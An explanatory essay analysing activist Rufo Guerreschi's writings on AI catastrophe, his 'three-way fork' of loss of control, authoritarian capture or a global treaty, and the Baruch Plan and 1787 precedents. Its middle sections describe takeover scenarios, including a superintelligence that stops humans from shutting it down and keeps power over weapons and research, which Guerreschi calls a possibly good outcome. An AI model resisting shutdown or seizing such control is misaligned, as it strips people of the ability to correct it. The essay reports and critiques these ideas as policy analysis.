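# Rufo Guerreschi's views on AI catastrophe, loss of control and concentration of power

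## Who Rufo Guerreschi is and where he states his views

Rufo Guerreschi is an Italian activist and entrepreneur who campaigns for a binding global treaty on artificial intelligence. He worked for two decades on electronic democracy (software that lets the members of a party or association deliberate and decide online) and on digital security before he turned to AI in 2023. In 2014 he founded the Trustless Computing Association, now a Swiss non-profit. In July 2024 he convened the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a small alliance of campaign groups and advisers that he still leads. The name refers to a 1946 US proposal to put dangerous nuclear technology under an international authority whose decisions no state could veto.

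Guerreschi summed up his position in the opening sentence of an early 2026 appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. He wrote that the race to build superintelligence is bringing humanity to "a three-way fork": catastrophic loss of control over AI, "authoritarian capture" of its power, or a proper global treaty. By "proper" he means a treaty that reliably prevents superintelligence and grave misuse and also reduces the global concentration of power and wealth. A treaty that stopped dangerous AI by putting a few governments permanently in charge would not qualify. He calls it understandable that many people would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that turned into a dictatorship.

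### Background

Guerreschi wanted world institutions long before he worried about AI. In *Our Journey*, the Trustless Computing Association's history of itself, written occasionally in the first person, he dates his activism to 2000, when he met Troy Davis, son of the "world citizen" campaigner Garry Davis. He spent six months in New York as Troy Davis's deputy at the World Citizen Foundation, looking for ways to use the new internet to start global constituent assemblies. A constituent assembly is a meeting of delegates with a mandate to write a founding charter and adopt it by majority, without vetoes. He writes that nearly all his work since then has aimed to bring about such assemblies.

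Some of that work was commercial. He joined 4thPass, a Seattle company that made an early app store for mobile phones, and in 2004 founded Participatory Technologies, which supplied open-source e-democracy software to political organisations. According to a short biography from the Trustless Computing Association, he also headed Open Media Park, a project for a technology park in Rome. His non-commercial projects are more relevant to his views. He founded the Telematics Freedom Foundation in 2007 with a statute that would give the users of its platform control of the whole organisation once they numbered 10,000. His "CivicRoom" put a jury-like group of five citizens in charge of access to a server room, so that users did not have to trust the operator about what software was running inside.

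Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US surveillance persuaded him that ordinary computing was insecure down to the chip, and the association was his response. "Trustless" means that users do not have to trust any one maker or operator, because outsiders can inspect the design, manufacture and oversight. The association ran a conference series, Free and Safe in Cyberspace, from 2015, and promoted an international body to certify such systems. A linked start-up, TRUSTLESS.AI, closed in September 2023. By then Guerreschi had moved on to AI. On 28 June 2023 he launched the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, which called for three new intergovernmental organisations, including his certification body.

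### The terms he uses

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far surpasses the most gifted humans at nearly all intellectual work. In his June 2024 essay *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a Baruch Plan*, Guerreschi contrasts it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term that people apply to anything from a machine with many of an average person's abilities to one that equals the smartest person at everything.

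Recursive self-improvement is AI improving the design of AI, so that each generation speeds up the next. A superintelligence could by definition do the work of the best AI scientists and chip designers, so Guerreschi thinks it would most likely start such a cycle and that no human could then stop it. He treats superintelligence and runaway self-improvement as almost the same thing, so much of the danger is already part of what he means by "superintelligence".

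Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers, users or humanity want. Guerreschi distinguishes an aligned AI from a merely "safe" one, which would not kill or injure large numbers of people but might do nothing else for them.

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Guerreschi's good outcomes include one in which nobody can shut the AI down but it looks after people anyway. Concentration of power means that a few states, firms or people gain lasting, unaccountable power. Guerreschi calls its extreme form "authoritarian capture", and he expects it if humans do keep control of AI, because some particular person or group would then hold that control.

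### The texts in date order

Guerreschi's substantial writing on AI begins on 18 October 2023 with *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (Guerreschi, 2023), which asked states to hold a two-month assembly in Geneva in 2025. The essay's lasting contribution is two requirements. AI must be "human-controllable", to guard against accidents, misuse and loss of control, and "humanity-controlled", so that it remains accountable to nations and individuals. Each of the two bad outcomes in the later fork results from failing one of these requirements. The essay also sketched three bodies: a jointly owned AI lab, a safety agency with power to enforce prohibitions, and an agency for secure computing.

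On 23 April 2024 he opened a one-page version for signature, the Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024). Forty individuals signed it, including Guerreschi, Richard Falk, an emeritus professor at Princeton, and Elisabetta Trenta, a former Italian defence minister. It adds the prediction that, by default, one, two or a handful of states and their security agencies will try to manage AI as they managed nuclear weapons, and will fail even at safety. The signatories also describe AI as a chance to "harness an immense global risk" and create federal institutions that could serve as a model for other global problems. This conclusion is convenient for Guerreschi, who had wanted such institutions since 2000. It may still be right, but the risks of AI have to justify it independently of his earlier cause.

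*Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* (Guerreschi, 2024) set out his first full argument from the Baruch Plan on 12 June 2024. His essay on superintelligence followed two weeks later, in reaction to Safe Superintelligence, the company that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had just founded. The essay is his most careful treatment of the concepts. In it he accepts that outcomes could be good as well as bad, and rates the likelihood of keeping control of a superintelligence as "exceedingly low" without calling it zero. In July, Guerreschi's three-paragraph *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* made the coalition the main means of pursuing the same aims.

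Guerreschi (2025) made his case on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a central subject, in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, posted on 30 January. He raised loss of control alongside an "immense AI-driven concentration of power and wealth", and named Donald Trump and Xi Jinping as the leaders who stood to gain from acting. He still wanted a constituent assembly, and he argued against leaving the treaty's terms to the United States and China alone. By September 2025 the campaign had narrowed its focus to the people around Trump. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that month defended this choice in terms of expected value, a common way of arguing on that forum, and readers voted it down to minus 11.

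The Strategic Memo is the longest statement of his views. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI published version 2.6, at 356 pages, on 30 December 2025, and version 2.9 in August 2026. Guerreschi calls it an "operational playbook" for persuasion, not a policy white paper. He counts more than 170 pages of psychological profiles of people who might sway Trump, such as Vice President JD Vance, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Pope Leo XIV. The treaty-making sections include enforcement mechanisms meant to prevent both superintelligence and authoritarian rule.

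The early 2026 appeal, which describes three possible paths, summarizes these views for donors. On its late 2026 funding page, the coalition argues more bluntly that research on aligning AI, understanding its inner workings and governing computing power does not matter unless the United States and China agree to lead a treaty before superintelligence arrives. The page's tagline begins "Building the political will", but in April 2024 Guerreschi and his co-signatories wrote that the world did not lack political will and needed a better way of making treaties.

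### What the texts can and cannot establish

Guerreschi states his views in essays, speeches and fundraising appeals. These are good evidence of what he believes and how his emphasis has changed, but he does not test his beliefs in them. He reports no experiments on AI systems and draws his factual support mostly from history, opinion polls and other people's warnings.

He also adapts his case to his readers. He tells potential allies in Trump's circle that a treaty would secure American economic leadership, prevent Chinese dominance and leave Trump a legacy worth "100 Nobel Peace Prizes". The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI's *The ASI Race*, a draft programme from March 2026 for a symposium in Rome, raises the question of whether a US-China deal could strengthen "Western, humanist, and Catholic values" and contain China. In the June 2024 keynote he had criticised Washington for turning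 the AI race into a crusade against China, and had argued that most of the world does not regard the United States as morally superior. These positions do not flatly contradict each other, since a treaty could serve several interests at once. He tells every audience that both dangers are real and near, that current diplomacy cannot meet them, and that only a bold global treaty can. These claims are a better guide to his convictions than the inducements he offers particular readers.

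The plans in these texts also need caution, because their dates differ. In the October 2023 essay, Guerreschi scheduled the first Harnessing AI Risk conference for March 2024. The association's history gives November 2024 as the planned date of the first summit. In *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, an earlier funding page from around the end of 2024, he put it in spring 2025. But on the same page he frankly lists ways the project might fail, starting with a lack of buy-in from the superpowers.

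### Members, money and outside attention

In the 2026 appeal, Guerreschi counts ten non-governmental organisations and more than forty advisers in the coalition. At least one of the larger members, PauseAI, has confirmed that it joined. It campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development and announced its membership to volunteers in *CBPAI*. The ten also include the International Congress for the Governance of AI, which the Trustless Computing Association's *Partners* page describes as "now dormant", and AITreaty.org, which the page describes as an initiative that hopes to become an organisation. Guerreschi does much of the work himself, and on the earlier funding page he credited himself with 750 of the roughly 1,800 volunteer hours listed.

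The coalition has a very small budget. It reports $70,000 in total funding: $60,000 in February 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and $10,000 in October 2025 from Ryan Kidd. In mid-2026 Guerreschi wrote that the fund had notified him of a further $45,000. He spends about $7,500 a month. He is the only full-time director, with a part-time operations chief and no office. By late 2026 he was asking for $30,000 to cover the next 90 days while he sought about $800,000 for the following 18 months. By comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants of about $1.5 million to PauseAI's global organisation in its 2026 round.

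The coalition's name does not appear in the fund's published results for 2025 or 2026. That is only weak evidence against Guerreschi's account, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund says in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) that it lists most of its recommendations, not all, and that it makes some "speculation grants" before a round is complete. Guerreschi also names Tallinn among the prominent people who have independently suggested a Baruch Plan for AI. Tallinn did so in December 2023, before the grant, but he now also backs the coalition.

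Guerreschi's figures are inconsistent. He gives the memo's length as 350, 356 and more than 370 pages, sometimes within a single post. On the funding page he says the memo draws on more than 667 sources, but in a reply to a reader he claimed that many "per target". He dates the association's founding to 2014 in one account and 2015 in another. These inconsistencies don't affect his argument about AI, but they are a reason not to take his reports of the campaign's reach at face value.

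Guerreschi has received almost no independent coverage. The website Other News republished his June 2024 essay as *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, Only a "Baruch Plan for AI" Can Save Us* but did not examine its claims. News organisations do report on similar ideas from other people. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered an essay that warns of both loss of control and concentration of power and recommends an international deal to slow the AI race.

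The most substantial outside reaction comes from a handful of LessWrong readers who replied to the appeal Guerreschi posted there, *Persuading Trump of a proper US-China-led AI treaty* (Guerreschi, 2026). One thought his supporting document read like the work of a language model, and compared his hopes for Trump to betting that a gambler deep in debt will start making good bets because he needs a win. Another liked the idea and planned to donate, but doubted that people who were "odd and not-well-connected" could persuade the powerful. Guerreschi answered that he grew up wealthy in Italy, came second in a national golf championship, and had spent years in the social circles of Miami Beach and Sardinia's Emerald Coast. Both readers questioned how he planned to get a treaty, but didn't address his claim that the world needs one.

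## Why he expects loss of control or rule by a few

In a June 2024 essay responding to Ilya Sutskever's new company, Guerreschi explained why he expects either loss of control or rule by a few.

### From superintelligence to the two dangers

In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, Guerreschi writes that a superintelligence could do AI research itself and so would most likely set off unstoppable self-improvement. He asks the reader to imagine a being that processes information a million times faster than the most brilliant person, works on many tasks at once across the globe, and improves itself at an accelerating rate. He therefore rates the chance of keeping control of such a system as "exceedingly low", although people might find ways to influence it.

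Finally, he supposes that control succeeds anyway. He writes that under today's global governance, control would "most certainly" fall to the leaders of the state behind the developer, or to some of that state's political and security elites. They would hold immense and lasting power without democratic consent. In the version of the essay published by Other News, he says only that control will "likely" go to them. He gives no reasoning in either version that explains the difference, so "most certainly" is probably just emphasis.

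This argument doesn't explain why people would give a self-improving AI the chips, electricity and permission it would need, at least at first. Guerreschi's explanation is the race between the US and China. He asks readers to imagine running either country's national security agencies, with tens of billions to spend and a rival who might pull far ahead in military AI. He suggests they would press on, even at the risk of setting off a runaway superintelligence. This is one of his better points, because neither side has to want that outcome, only to fear it less than it fears the other side.

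He also says that the race is fundamentally between two groups of states, led by the United States and China, although the press describes it as a race between companies. His evidence for this is thinner. He notes that Sutskever's company would work from California and Israel, that Israel had openly bought NVIDIA's AI chips, and that the head of SoftBank, an investment group with Middle Eastern state money behind it, announced the next day that he was born to realize superintelligence. This shows that governments are interested, but not that they direct the companies. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's 2024 plan for a jointly owned AI lab, similarly argues that the US government must share the companies' aim because it has neither stopped nor questioned them, but governments fail to act for many other reasons.

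Guerreschi had been less sure five weeks before the June essay. In *OpenAI's disbandment of its AI alignment team*, he wrote that the superpowers' security agencies had not yet stepped in as they did for nuclear technology in 1946, and he could only guess why. They might think they could manage AI covertly, they might share the outlook of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, or they might have warned their political leaders without success. By September 2025 he was describing a race between companies, and he named OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and Meta. If companies stayed in charge, power would rest with a few executives instead of a few presidents and security chiefs, which would hardly be more democratic.

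### What could happen after control is lost

Guerreschi thinks humans could lose control of AI without disaster. In the June 2024 essay he describes a good case, in which the AI has a durable interest in preserving and helping humanity. It would keep some global powers for itself, stopping anyone from turning it off, controlling nuclear weapons and bioweapons research, and restricting some other advanced research. In return, people would be safe for the long term and live considerably better on average.

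It is surprising that a campaigner for democracy calls this outcome good, because an AI with permanent power over weapons and science would be neither "human-controllable" nor "humanity-controlled", the two requirements he set in October 2023. He seems to judge this case by how people fare, not by who governs them. He says little about why an AI that nobody controls would keep caring for people, except to suggest that its initial design might raise the odds, perhaps substantially.

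In the bad cases, the AI harms or kills many people, or everyone. It might turn on people because they stood in its way, used resources it wanted or could put an end to it. Programming errors could make it destructive, and so could the lack of anything like human ethics. Or it might pursue a task so aggressively that it ignores the side effects. Under the same heading of AI takeover, Guerreschi lists crime lords, terrorist gangs, rogue states and billionaires who use a superintelligence for their own ends. These people would be controlling the system, so they belong with the dangers of successful control, and his two branches are less separate than he suggests.

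His outlook was darker in September 2025, when he wrote for effective altruists that every path to superintelligence without global coordination probably ends in human extinction or near-extinction (which he called the worst case), a lasting dystopia under a misaligned AI, or possibly massive suffering among conscious digital beings, who could number in the quintillions. He did not list the benevolent AI he had mentioned in 2024, though by saying "probably" he did not rule it out.

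In 2024 Guerreschi wrote that a protective superintelligence would be good for humanity whether or not it was conscious. A year later he was also concerned about the AI's own experience, including its suffering, and wanted any AI consciousness that emerged to be happy. He acknowledged that he had refined this part of his treaty proposal after reading the forum's discussions, so he was partly fitting it to readers who already cared about digital minds. He has kept some interest in the subject since. In the draft programme for its 2026 Rome symposium, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI asks about the implications of AI systems that may "approach or simulate consciousness", which leaves open whether such systems would feel anything.

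### Why he thinks alignment is not enough

Guerreschi doubts that solving alignment, which many researchers hope will prevent the bad cases, would be enough, partly because not everyone would use the solution. In his early 2026 appeal, he wrote that a perfect alignment technique would not matter unless every frontier lab in the world had to adopt it. One careless lab could build the uncontrollable system that the others had avoided. Labs in a race would also be tempted to skip any safety method that slowed them down.

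This is hard to reconcile with an assumption in the June 2024 essay. In the Other News version, Guerreschi says there may be several superintelligences but "we'll assume there will just be one". If there is only one, only the lab that builds it needs the technique. He could fairly reply that nobody knows in advance which lab that will be. Still, a technique adopted by the two or three labs most likely to build it would remove much of the danger, so it is an exaggeration to say that the technique would not matter.

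His other reason is that solving alignment would make an AI obey orders without settling whose orders it should obey. In May 2024, Guerreschi treated his two requirements, that AI be human-controllable and humanity-controlled, as the technical and governance halves of one problem.

He also suspected OpenAI of wanting to reach superintelligence first so that it could instil its own values and safeguards in the dominant AI. Guerreschi considers Sutskever well-intentioned, and Sutskever hoped to build in values such as liberty and democracy. But this would still be rule by a few, even if nobody gave the AI orders afterwards, because its makers would have chosen the values that everyone else had to live under.

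By late 2026 the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI was dismissing such research altogether unless a US-China treaty came first. Earlier that year Guerreschi had called his campaign a complement to technical work, which he said might supply the knowledge a treaty needs. This milder view is easier to defend, because governments could hardly verify a treaty without some way to track computing power, and they could not judge whether a superintelligence was safe without the research.

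### A worked example

A short calculation shows how better control could make a bad outcome more likely. The numbers are purely illustrative and are not Guerreschi's estimates.

Let c be the chance that humans keep control of a superintelligence, h the share of uncontrolled outcomes that are bad, and k the share of controlled outcomes in which a few people capture power. The chance of a bad outcome is then (1 − c)h + ck. Suppose h is 0.7 and k is 0.9.

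| Chance of control (c) | Uncontrolled and bad | Controlled and captured | Total chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

Raising c from 0.1 to 0.6 would be a major success for alignment research, yet it would increase the total, because k is larger than h: a controlled outcome is more likely to be bad than an uncontrolled one. If better institutions brought k down to 0.3, the same progress on control would cut the total from 0.66 to 0.46. This is why Guerreschi insists on addressing the governance half of the problem.

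But the formula counts extinction and capture as equally bad. People can outlive a dictatorship and sometimes overthrow it, but they can't recover from extinction. In the table, better control cuts the chance of an uncontrolled disaster from 0.63 to 0.28. With these numbers, it is worth having as long as capture is less than about 78% as bad as the typical uncontrolled disaster. If capture is half as bad, the weighted total of the two risks falls from about 0.68 to 0.55. Guerreschi himself ranks extinction as the worst case, so he needs a further argument to treat the two as equal. He could argue that a dictatorship backed by a superintelligence might be permanent, which would narrow the gap between them.

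The calculation also shows a problem with how he presents the two dangers. If the chance of control is exceedingly low, as he thinks, then human capture of a superintelligence is unlikely too, because it requires control. At c = 0.1, capture makes up only an eighth of the total risk, and at c = 0.01 barely more than a hundredth. Anthony Aguirre goes further in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He describes even AGI as "power-absorbing rather than power-granting", so anyone who expects to rule with it will be disappointed.

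In his January 2025 introduction to the coalition, Guerreschi described an immense concentration of power and wealth as already under way. Weaker AI, which people do control, could give a government or company a lasting advantage well before anyone built a superintelligence. This danger doesn't depend on anyone controlling a superintelligence, so it is a sounder basis for giving concentration of power as much weight as loss of control. Guerreschi doesn't develop this argument in the June 2024 essay.

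### Definitions and missing paths

Guerreschi comes close to admitting that his definition of superintelligence decides in advance whether it can be controlled when he writes that the likelihood of control "may largely be a matter of terminology". He thinks that humans, helped by trustworthy "narrow" AIs (systems limited to particular kinds of task), might create very advanced AI that delivered most of the benefits of superintelligence at an acceptable risk. Many people, including Sutskever, might call this a safe superintelligence, but Guerreschi prefers to call it the most capable AGI and narrow AI that humans can still control. Because he puts controllable systems in a separate category, the systems he still calls superintelligence are bound to look uncontrollable.

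In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the actor Stephen Fry similarly says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. But a definition can't settle this, because extreme skill at intellectual work does not by itself determine what a system will aim at or whether it will resist correction. Guerreschi's points about speed and scale do give reasons to expect trouble, since people can't check work they can't follow. They don't show how capable a system can become before people can no longer correct it, and that limit would determine which systems are safe to build.

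The three-way fork also leaves out some paths, including slow progress caused by technical obstacles. Guerreschi goes from an AI that can do AI research to an intelligence explosion without estimating how long each round of improvement would take. If chip shortages or slow experiments stretched the process over many years, people would have more time to test systems and correct mistakes. In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe a future in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. They had earlier predicted that the race would end in extinction or irreversible concentration of power, which is nearly Guerreschi's fork. Axios reported that they want to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Their plan relies on an international deal, so it is a variant of his treaty path, whereas a slowdown from technical obstacles would need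 no treaty.

Guerreschi also leaves out the possibility of a balance among several powers. *AI 2040*, by Larsen and colleagues, describes dozens of companies catching up with the leaders under "mutually assured compute destruction", which is modelled on nuclear deterrence but threatens the computing power behind AI. Guerreschi ruled out such a balance by assuming a single superintelligence, but he relied on something like it elsewhere. Under the 2024 lab plan, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative would seek "mutual dependency" with the superpowers by bringing in states that hold scarce parts of the chip supply chain. If smaller states could achieve that, power need not end up with one government.

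But a balance would do more to prevent capture than to prevent loss of control. If five independent projects each had a 10% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 41%.

Guerreschi also says little about how courts, the legislature, elections and the press might check US leaders who controlled a superintelligence. He does give reasons to doubt these checks. In his June 2024 keynote, he said that big technology companies and the security apparatus have undue influence over American democratic institutions. He added that half the country thought the last presidential election was stolen, while the other half thought the former president had attempted a coup. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative likewise warns of "substantial risks" of authoritarian shifts in some AI superpowers. These reasons suggest the checks could fail, but for "most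 certainly" to be right, they would have to fail nearly every time. A stronger argument is that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey, and an obedient superintelligence could replace them.

### The public lab and the ban

Guerreschi has proposed both building the world's most capable AI and banning superintelligence. Both ideas date from the start of his work on AI. In June 2023, his *Harnessing AI Risk* proposed a global lab that would aim for "global supremacy" in safe and controllable AI, and an agency that would enforce a ban on dangerous AI development outside the lab.

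The 2024 plan, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, describes the lab as a consortium of states and AI companies that the member states would run democratically. The first seven states and the first seven companies to join would get temporary privileges. The lab would need at least $15 billion to start, and five to ten times more each year to stay at the frontier, unless more efficient designs appeared. Two years of such growth would raise the sum to between $375 billion and $1.5 trillion. By around the end of 2024, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI was asking for several hundred billion dollars.

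The lab would mainly develop AI that humans can control. But in the June 2024 essay Guerreschi also promised it a sizeable research programme on "safe and beneficial superintelligence", because competition might force it to try to build it before others did. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative says that, after wide participation and reflection, the new organisation might substantially relax its rules against loss of control, or even "intentionally unleash a Superintelligence". It might do so because safety science had advanced, or because someone else was about to release something more dangerous. The initiative adds that many AI scientists privately think a loss of control could turn out well for humanity, but names none of them.

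In September 2025 Guerreschi called for a treaty that would reliably ban superintelligence everywhere until there was strong evidence that it would be safe for humanity, conscious and happy. The treaty would also prohibit uploads of human brains that could suffer, set up oversight of the welfare of any conscious systems it approved, and give those systems rights.

The two plans can fit together. If governments may lift the ban based on evidence, somebody must produce that evidence, and a single lab under international control is a reasonable candidate. Guerreschi also has a reason not to want a permanent ban. He wrote in his *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs..."* that AI's greatest potential by far is to make nearly all humans radically happier. His 2025 conditions do not include human control, so a benevolent AI that nobody could switch off might meet them,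 much like the good case in the June 2024 essay.

The 2024 plan and the 2025 ban conflict over when to release a superintelligence. Under the 2024 plan, the organisation could release one that was not very safe on the grounds that a rival's would be worse. The 2025 ban required evidence of safety first, and Guerreschi made no exception for a rival about to break the rules. The difference partly reflects whom he expected to take part. He thought the 2024 process could start with as few as seven states and without the superpowers, so its lab would have had competitors. The United States and China were to lead the 2025 treaty, which was to bind everyone.

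The member states would need the emergency option only if someone evaded that treaty. They would then face the choice that the 2024 plan tried to prepare for, and the lab would reason much as Guerreschi says OpenAI does, racing to release its own system before someone else released a worse one. The lab would have a stronger democratic claim than OpenAI to make that decision, but it would still be a single institution deciding for everyone, probably in a hurry and with no way to reverse the decision.

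A separate difficulty is that the consciousness condition would forbid a superintelligence that feels nothing, which would be the safest kind if the aim is to prevent suffering. Guerreschi may think that a mind so powerful ought to have a life worth living, or that it would care more about people if it had feelings. But scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in a machine, let alone for happiness, and unless they find one, a ban with this condition would in practice be permanent.

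## His historical case for a binding global treaty

A ban on superintelligence would need a body strong enough to enforce it everywhere. Guerreschi cites two historical episodes to show that states could create one. In 1946 the United States offered to put its atomic monopoly under international control, and in 1787 delegates from the American states designed a federal union to replace a weak league. He wants a treaty that shares the aims of the 1946 offer and is drafted the way the delegates designed their union.

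### What the Baruch Plan proposed

The plan began as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants drafted for the State Department. They assumed that inspectors alone could not stop a country from secretly building bombs, so they proposed a UN agency called the Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's bomb materials from the mine onwards and run every facility with a military use. Countries could still have nuclear power plants, with the authority's licence and fuel. The authority would spread its own plants across several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

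President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal at the UN, and Baruch made it tougher. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists his changes. Baruch left mining and refining to private industry and kept the authority's monopoly for activities "potentially dangerous to world security". His plan would also punish violators swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, and end the Security Council veto on atomic matters. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, starting with a survey of Soviet resources, so it could have collected that information and then walked away.

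In his June 2024 keynote, Guerreschi said the plan's governing body would have consisted of eleven states without vetoes: the five permanent members of the Security Council and six elected by the General Assembly. He concluded that the plan would have amounted to "a federal and democratic world government". "Federal" is fair, since states would have ceded authority over one dangerous technology and kept the rest, but "world government" is too strong for the same reason. "Democratic" is the weakest of the three claims, because five of the eleven seats were permanent, no citizen would have voted for any of them, and Stalin's government would have filled one. In the early stages, the United States would also have been the only country with atomic bombs, under a treaty that might punish violators with an atomic attack, which is a dangerous concentration of power by Guerreschi's own standards.

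Guerreschi is right that international control of nuclear weapons, an extreme idea, became official US policy less than a year after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe also conclude that proposals that normally look naive can become policy when a technology is disruptive enough and politics is in crisis. But Guerreschi adds that the plan came less from Hiroshima than from scientists who foresaw a huge growth in nuclear weapons, so he hopes for an AI treaty before any AI catastrophe. The history doesn't support him well on this point. The physicist Niels Bohr took the same warning to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, and Roosevelt came away thinking Bohr might be a security risk. Governments took up international control only after the bomb had destroyed two cities.

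### Why it failed

In the final vote in December 1946, ten countries supported the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Guerreschi said in the keynote that the plan "failed to pass the veto of each" of the five permanent members, which makes it sound as if all five had blocked it, when only the Soviet Union did.

He also makes the two superpowers look closer than they were. In his June 2024 essay, Guerreschi called the Soviet counterproposal "similar". Guerreschi and Savio wrote in *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention...* that neither plan was subject to the veto. In fact, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, insisted on keeping the veto. His plan would have banned atomic weapons and required existing ones to be destroyed within three months, but left each country to punish violations under its own laws. The Americans wanted Soviet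 secrets before disarming, while the Soviets wanted the Americans to disarm first.

Guerreschi blames the way states negotiated, arguing that a bold treaty will never pass if any great power can block it. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for several other reasons. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked like a mortal threat to Moscow. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb as a deterrent and a source of diplomatic leverage, and they expected to stay ahead for years. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Critics at the time, including Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the original report, thought Baruch's fight over the veto was pointless because the other countries could threaten war against a violator whether or not it had a veto.

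Acheson was talking about a veto over punishment, while Guerreschi is more concerned with a veto over adopting the treaty in the first place. But the 1946 vote is a problem for his case there too. The Baruch Plan got ten votes out of twelve, or 83%, and would have passed under the rule he and Savio propose, which lets a charter take effect once 65% of the participating states have ratified it. The Soviet Union would have stayed outside and kept developing the bomb it tested in August 1949.

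Guerreschi and Savio also write that states created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 only after all five permanent members had solid nuclear weapons capabilities. But France first tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, so the agency came earlier in the spread of nuclear weapons than they suggest, though it was much weaker than Baruch's authority. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, a blog history also written with superintelligence in mind, draws the opposite lesson from the episode, that a limited agency with specific enforcement tasks may be far more feasible than a monopoly.

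Nuclear technology was in some ways easier to control by treaty than AI is. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states controlled nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead in AI, and that outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than a dangerous AI project. A country that can reliably retaliate also gains little from more warheads, but there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. However, Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that today's great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and had less directly opposed interests. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, an Oxford study, finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, so a superintelligence treaty would be the first.

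### The model of 1787

Guerreschi proposes to get around the veto by starting without the great powers. In 1786 five American states met at Annapolis and called for a larger convention. That convention met in Philadelphia the next year and drafted a constitution by majority vote. The constitution would take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, although the Articles of Confederation, then in force, allowed any single state to block such a change.

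In his version, about seven states from different parts of the world would agree on the mandate and election rules for a global assembly on AI, then invite all the others. Guerreschi would give more voting weight to richer, more populous and more powerful states, because three billion people cannot read or have no internet connection. The extra weight would lapse within a fixed number of years, as poorer countries caught up. The United States and China could join only together.

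The analogy holds in one important respect, since a few American states did start a process that escaped a rule of unanimity. But those states already shared a congress, a legal tradition and a recent war against a common enemy, and they were not racing to build weapons against each other. The constitution also bound only the states that ratified it. Virginia and New York, two of the most important, joined after the ninth state had approved it, and the union would have been badly weakened without them. Rhode Island held out until 1790, when the Senate voted to cut off its trade. Seven small or medium-sized states would have to put similar pressure on the United States and China, whereas in the American case large states were pressing a small one.

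His other precedents have similar problems. In January 2025, Guerreschi also cited the Swiss federation, but the Swiss wrote their 1848 constitution just after a civil war had settled which cantons would get their way. In the keynote he pointed to the International Criminal Court, which began with a campaign by Trinidad and Tobago and the World Federalist Movement and gained 124 member states. The court is good evidence that small states can create a serious institution. But neither the United States nor China has joined it, and a ban on superintelligence, unlike a court, can't do useful work without them.

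The rule that the two superpowers must join at the same time makes this worse. It would stop the organisation from becoming one side's alliance against the other, but it would also give each a veto again, because either China or the United States could keep the other out by refusing to join.

Guerreschi and Savio argue that the assembly would be worthwhile even if the superpowers stayed away, because its members would be in a stronger position to bargain with them over trade and safety rules. That is plausible, but a stronger bargaining position would be much less valuable than a binding global treaty.

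### From seven states to two leaders

By January 2025 Guerreschi was offering the great powers more say, but he still insisted that the world could not rely on the United States and China to define the treaty, "even in the best case scenario". He argued that nobody outside the talks could judge their progress until the text was public, and that other countries would refuse to obey very strict bans they had not helped to write.

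A year later he wrote in his appeal on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum that "it is all in the hands of two men". He argued that a perfect treaty with 100 signatories would not matter without the United States and China, and that neither Trump nor Xi was likely to join one led by somebody else. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI made what it called "a major strategic pivot", from working with many states to persuading people with influence over Trump. By late 2026 it was calling Trump "the bottleneck" and holding private consultations in Washington on what a treaty might contain.

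The new strategy fits the history better than the old one. In 1946 a large majority without the Soviet Union was of little use, and the Baruch Plan was one superpower's proposal to its rival rather than the work of an assembly. But Guerreschi's two reasons from January 2025 still apply. If Trump and Xi agree on a text in private, Brazil or India will still have to decide whether to admit inspectors under rules they had no part in writing.

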